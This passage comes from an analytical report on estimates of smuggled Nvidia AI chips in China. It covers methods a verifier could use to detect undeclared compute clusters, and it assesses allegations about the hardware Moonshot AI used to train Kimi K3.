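Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used the first approach in 2025. They estimated the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market and multiplied it by the number of chips each sold in a year. Both figures are uncertain, and a seller might handle anywhere from a few hundred chips to 12,000, so the estimate for 2024 ranges from 20,000 to 800,000 chips. ChinaTalk projected this estimate through 2025.

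Epoch AI used both approaches. The first started with the cases of diversion abroad alleged in indictments and news reports, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second approach, a more detailed version of the CNAS calculation, gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

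The first method relies heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. The alleged diversions through Megaspeed and through employees of the server maker Supermicro account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in warehouses, the listed total would fall by almost 40%, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

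The newest estimate is larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, based on its own data.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips, or about 103,000 H100-equivalents | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
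| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Stated as a minimum |

The SemiAnalysis figure can be converted using the electricity an H100 and its surrounding equipment need:

1.5 billion watts ÷ 1,453 watts per H100 ≈ 1.03 million H100-equivalents

If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and other overheads, the result falls to between 600,000 and 940,000. The result rises if many of the chips are Blackwells, because they do more arithmetic per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* expresses the same estimate as up to 1.5 million chips, which implies about one kilowatt each. The conversion is therefore rough, but the result is in the same range as Epoch AI's and covers almost another year of smuggling.

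The 5,000 missing chips in the worked example are about 0.5% of a million and would be under 2% of Epoch AI's lowest figure. Even the bottom of the CNAS range for 2024, about 13,000 H100-equivalents, would be more than enough to account for them. National totals are weak evidence about any one developer, but a verifier can't dismiss undeclared hardware on the grounds that too few smuggled chips exist.

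In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, Chinese developers, honest or not, could have far more computing power than legal chip imports account for.

### Court cases and black-market prices

The Department of Justice says prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In the biggest case, they accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion of servers corresponds to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million of the servers to China, though they allege that most went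 there.

Another case, Operation Gatekeeper, became public on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China (The Wire China, 2026). It involved a Texas company, Hao Global. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s for the company and believes, based on a plea deal, that they reached China.

Most other known cases are smaller than the gap in the example. Of the 12 alleged diversions that Epoch AI lists, only four involve more than 5,000 chips. A developer could have bought from several smugglers, so a verifier shouldn't look only for one big shipment.

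Foreign investigators can lose track of chips once they cross another border. In March 2025, Singapore was investigating possible fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The minister in charge said officials were not certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to Fortune (2025), and Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Fortune also reported that Malaysia's trade minister said that month that Washington wanted to be sure servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". He said he had formed a task force to tighten the rules for data centres.

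The cost of a hidden cluster can be estimated from past sales of restricted chips. The Financial Times found, based on contracts, company documents and people involved, that traders sold $1 billion of these chips in China in the three months after the H20 ban (Engadget, *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). Epoch AI estimates that this bought about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $23,000 each. At that price, the missing 5,000 would cost about $114 million, three to four times the 90-day rent in the example.

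A developer that needed the chips for one run would save money by renting. But at $2.74 an hour, a year's rent is about $24,000 a chip, so a developer that needed them for several years might find smuggled chips cheaper. This comparison leaves out the cost of electricity and a building, and Downing reported that black-market prices had risen by November 2026.

Selling these chips inside China is not illegal, so buyers may leave ordinary paperwork. C4ADS searched Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. A private developer doesn't have to publish its purchases, but its bank and suppliers will have records.

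### Satellite images, electricity data and customs statistics

A verifier without access to private records has to look for a hidden cluster from outside. The sizes in this table are rough because they depend heavily on the site and on how much the verifier already knows.

| Evidence | What it can usually reveal | Chance of revealing 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A new data-centre campus of about 50 megawatts or more | Poor in an existing building |
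| National or regional electricity statistics | Growth of hundreds of megawatts | None |
| Electricity bills for single sites | An unexplained load of a few megawatts | Good at a small site, poor at a large one |
| National customs totals | Flows worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Poor |
| Records of single shipments | Even one server, if the description is honest | Depends on the labels |

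Satellites are best at finding large construction projects. Analysts can watch a campus go up over several months, count the cooling units and transformers, and estimate how much power it will use. A cluster of 5,000 H100s doesn't need a new campus. Its 625 servers would fit into about 160 racks, which take up roughly the floor area of a basketball court.

Many factories and ordinary data centres already use the 8–12 megawatts that the cluster and its cooling would need. If the developer put the chips in one of them, the power lines and perhaps the cooling units would already be there. An infrared image might show that the building gives off heat, but a factory or a data centre running websites would look much the same. High-resolution images are more useful once the verifier has an address and can look for recent changes there.

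National electricity statistics are of no use for this purpose. A 12-megawatt load running all year would use about 105 gigawatt-hours, around a thousandth of one per cent of China's total. Electricity bills for individual buildings are far more useful. The 6,000 chips that China declared in the example should draw about 9 megawatts, so another 5,000 in the same building would nearly double its computing load. But an operator could hide the increase at a larger data centre by switching off older servers. The developer could also spread the chips over ten sites, putting well under a megawatt of computing equipment at each.

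Customs statistics can show that something is wrong with a country's trade, as the roughly $3 billion gap in server trade between Malaysia and China did. In one alleged case on Epoch AI's list, 5,600 H100s were worth $140 million before any smugglers' markup, or $25,000 each. At that price, the 5,000 missing chips would be worth $125 million, only a small part of such a gap, and they might enter the country over many months, declared as something else.

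Records of individual shipments are more precise. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At the price the universities paid, that would buy about 440 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

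The verifier may do better by starting outside China. Every smuggled H100 has a serial number and a first buyer, usually in a country where the sale was legal. The verifier can ask large foreign buyers to produce the chips they bought, instead of searching thousands of Chinese buildings. The US licence and reporting requirements for five countries should make lists of these purchases more complete for new deliveries. If a buyer can't produce 5,000 H100s that it received before July, the verifier can look for their serial numbers when it inspects data centres in China.

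## Applying the checks to Moonshot's Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the most prominent case in which someone has alleged both access to chips abroad and illegally obtained hardware as explanations. No state has declared Moonshot's chips to a verifier, so there is no declaration to breach. But the same checks work if we use press reports about Moonshot's chips in place of the declared stock.

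### From the release to the US review

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Its announcement, *Kimi K3*, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models tested. So many people signed up that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and suspended new subscriptions, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

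On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of breaking US export rules. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The US bars the sale of the GB300, a Blackwell product, to Chinese companies. Kratsios did not name the party in Thailand, and he seems to have inferred what the chips were for, since he wrote "likely". He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the target as Claude Fable 5.

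Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. Moonshot's silence is hard to interpret. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, describes the alleged purchases as evading both Chinese import controls and American export controls, so admitting to them could have got Moonshot into trouble with both governments.

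A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began a review. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was compiling a list of countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use such chips remotely. Kratsios had alleged both illegal purchases and remote use, but only illegal purchases were clearly within BIS's powers at the time. He had not coordinated his post with Commerce. The review was a response to K3 and other strong Chinese models, so it is not evidence for his claims.

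### Moonshot's search for chips after the release

Three later reports are about chips that Moonshot was using or wanted to use after K3 was finished.

On 5 November, Tom's Hardware reported, citing CNBC, that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference. If the chips were Blackwells, 8,000 would be equivalent to about 20,000 H100s.

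Five days later, Bloomberg described financing documents for a deal in China itself. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot had supposedly agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). That is about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% above the US rate. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and it used them and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

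Moonshot disputed the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the owner and had not approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Someone may have removed a true entry or corrected a false one. Nvidia and Super Micro both said they did no business with the companies involved, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence.

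Later that month, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia because of the new US rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, the deal would have covered about 1,900 chips.

None of these deals can explain how Moonshot trained K3. The rental described in the Qingyang documents, if they are genuine, began after the release. It would also have supplied only about 640 H100-equivalents, assuming eight chips per server.

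### An estimate of K3's training compute

*一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that Moonshot has not published the number or type of chips used for K3's main training, the number of tokens or the chip-hours. Moonshot's model card does say that K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token. Rots (2026), in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, rebuilt the architecture from the technical report and got almost exactly the same count.

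The missing figure is the number of tokens, and Moonshot's older models offer some guidance:

- **Low:** 15.5 trillion tokens, the amount the company used for K2, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).
- **Middle:** 30.5 trillion. For K2.5, Moonshot trained K2's base model on another 15 trillion tokens, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
- **High:** 61 trillion, which simply doubles the middle figure.

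The table estimates training FLOP with the usual rule of thumb, then converts the results to chips using the utilisation and chip speed from the worked example.

| Tokens | Training FLOP | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Days on 20,000 H200s | Days on 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 16 | 107 |
| 30.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7,000 | 32 | 211 |
| 61 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 | 63 | 422 |

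The last two columns matter because of a report about Alibaba, discussed below. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, while an H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed.

The rule of thumb leaves out some of the work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined their abilities in one model. The company also created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines) for training and evaluation. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much computing these steps took. If the main run used 30.5 trillion tokens, the later stages could have used the same amount of computing again without pushing the total above the high estimate.

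Estimating K3's compute from its benchmark scores would be riskier. Moonshot says K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did, so an estimate that assumed K2's efficiency would be too high by about the same factor. If Kratsios is right about distillation, K3 also gained some ability from computing that Anthropic had paid for, which would make the scores an even worse guide to how many chips Moonshot had.

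### Comparing the estimate with Moonshot's known chips

Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, is the company's largest reported source of computing. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that they were, but did not deny the deal.

If the chips were H200s, there is no shortfall, because the cluster could have supplied even the high estimate in about nine weeks. Tripling the middle estimate, to allow for the narrowest margin Epoch AI uses, would raise the requirement to about 21,000 chips for 90 days, slightly more than the cluster has.

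If the chips were H20s, the cluster would have had the computing power of only about 3,000 H100s. It would have needed 211 days for the middle estimate, but only 170 days passed between the releases of K2.5 and K3. Moonshot could have started before K2.5 came out, but it also needed time for the later stages of training. Extra chips would then probably be part of the explanation. Whether there is a mismatch to explain therefore depends largely on the chip type.

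Moonshot probably had some older chips too. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) says that the company trained K2 on H800s, the weakened H100s that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. Training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which some 1,100 H800s could do in 90 days. Moonshot could have used these chips for K3 too, but many may have been needed for other work. Epoch AI has found that final training runs use only a minority of developers' research compute, and Moonshot also had users to serve.

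The cluster's location matters as much as its chip type, because Alibaba has computing capacity both in China and abroad. If the cluster was in China, Moonshot was renting domestically, so the capacity ledger would need another term for chips rented from other domestic companies, and a Chinese declaration should list these chips under Alibaba. Their location alone would not show whether they were there legally, because H200s can enter China under licence but US officials say smugglers also bring them in.

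If one GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the same as a B200, doing the whole run on GB300s in Thailand in 90 days would have taken about 1,400 chips on the low estimate, 2,800 on the middle one and 5,600 on the high one, or roughly 20, 39 or 78 racks of 72 chips. The accusation doesn't include a chip count to compare with these estimates.

Moonshot may also have wanted the chips for answering users' requests. In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) tested K3 on several kinds of server and found that it fits on one B300 server but not on one B200 server. Moonshot therefore had a good reason to want the newest Blackwells for this purpose, even if it had trained K3 on other chips.

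### Which explanation the evidence favours

The Blackwell fingerprint that Unemployment Labs found in K3's weights supports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had access to Blackwells. The fingerprint concerns only the starting weights, so Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Alibaba's H200s. It is also equally consistent with the Blackwells being in Thailand or in China.

K3's 4-bit weights are weaker evidence that Moonshot used Blackwell chips because, according to the model card, Moonshot prepared K3 for this format only from fine-tuning onward.

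| Evidence | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kratsios on GB300s in Thailand | Overseas access | No published chip count, and the purpose was a guess |
| Kratsios on acquired GB300 servers | Probably hardware in China | The quoted words don't say where the servers were |
| Alibaba's 20,000-chip cluster | Rental, at home or abroad | Alibaba disputes the chip type |
| H800s used for K2 | Hardware in China | Moonshot could have bought them legally, and K3 needed far more |
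| Blackwell fingerprint | Both equally | It can't show a location or an amount of training |
| Qingyang documents | Hardware in China | The deal came after K3, and Moonshot disputes it |
| Talks in Europe and the Indonesian deal | Overseas rental, weakly | Both concern later computing |
| Suspended subscriptions | Neither | Any popular service can run short of chips |

Kratsios may have had intelligence that he couldn't publish, but outsiders can't check it. The later deals show that Moonshot was willing to rent abroad, and the disputed documents, if accurate, show that it was also willing to use restricted chips in China. A verifier can't determine from either what Moonshot did in the first half of 2026.

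There is good evidence that Moonshot had access to Blackwells, and reasonable evidence that it trained K3 on chips that Alibaba supplied. The public evidence doesn't establish that Moonshot trained any part of K3 in Thailand, or that it needed smuggled chips to train the model.

### Records that would settle the question

A verifier would need only a few of the records from the worked example.

| Record | Holder | Who could ask for it | What it would settle |
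|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation record for the 20,000-chip cluster | Alibaba | China's government, the host state if the cluster is abroad, or Moonshot for its own share | The chips' type, location and dates of use |
| Training log with token counts and checkpoints | Moonshot | China's government, or a verifier with Moonshot's consent | How much computing K3 needed |
| Contract and allocation record for the GB300s | The unnamed party in Thailand | Thailand's government | Whether Moonshot had enough of them before July |
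| Delivery records for the acquired GB300 servers | Nvidia, server makers and resellers | The US government, at least for American companies | Where the servers went, and when |

The White House could make the last two much easier to obtain by naming the party in Thailand and publishing any serial numbers it has. It would have to weigh that against the risk of exposing its sources.

Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, which may give investors some figures before any government gets them. Epoch AI has used disclosed financial figures to estimate computing costs at two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, the chip-hours in the table would cost $21–83 million. Moonshot's total spending on computing could show whether it had the budget for such a run, but not which chips it used. A list of its main suppliers would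 be more useful if it named the company in Thailand.

The verifier should seek Alibaba's record first. If it shows that Moonshot used 20,000 H200s for most of that spring, those chips would be enough to explain K3, and any GB300s would be for export-control investigators to pursue. If it shows H20s, the verifier should check Moonshot's training log to see how many tokens K3 was trained on. The H20s could have completed a main run of 15.5 trillion tokens in about three and a half months. For 30 trillion or more, Moonshot would probably have needed other chips, and the verifier would need the records from Thailand.
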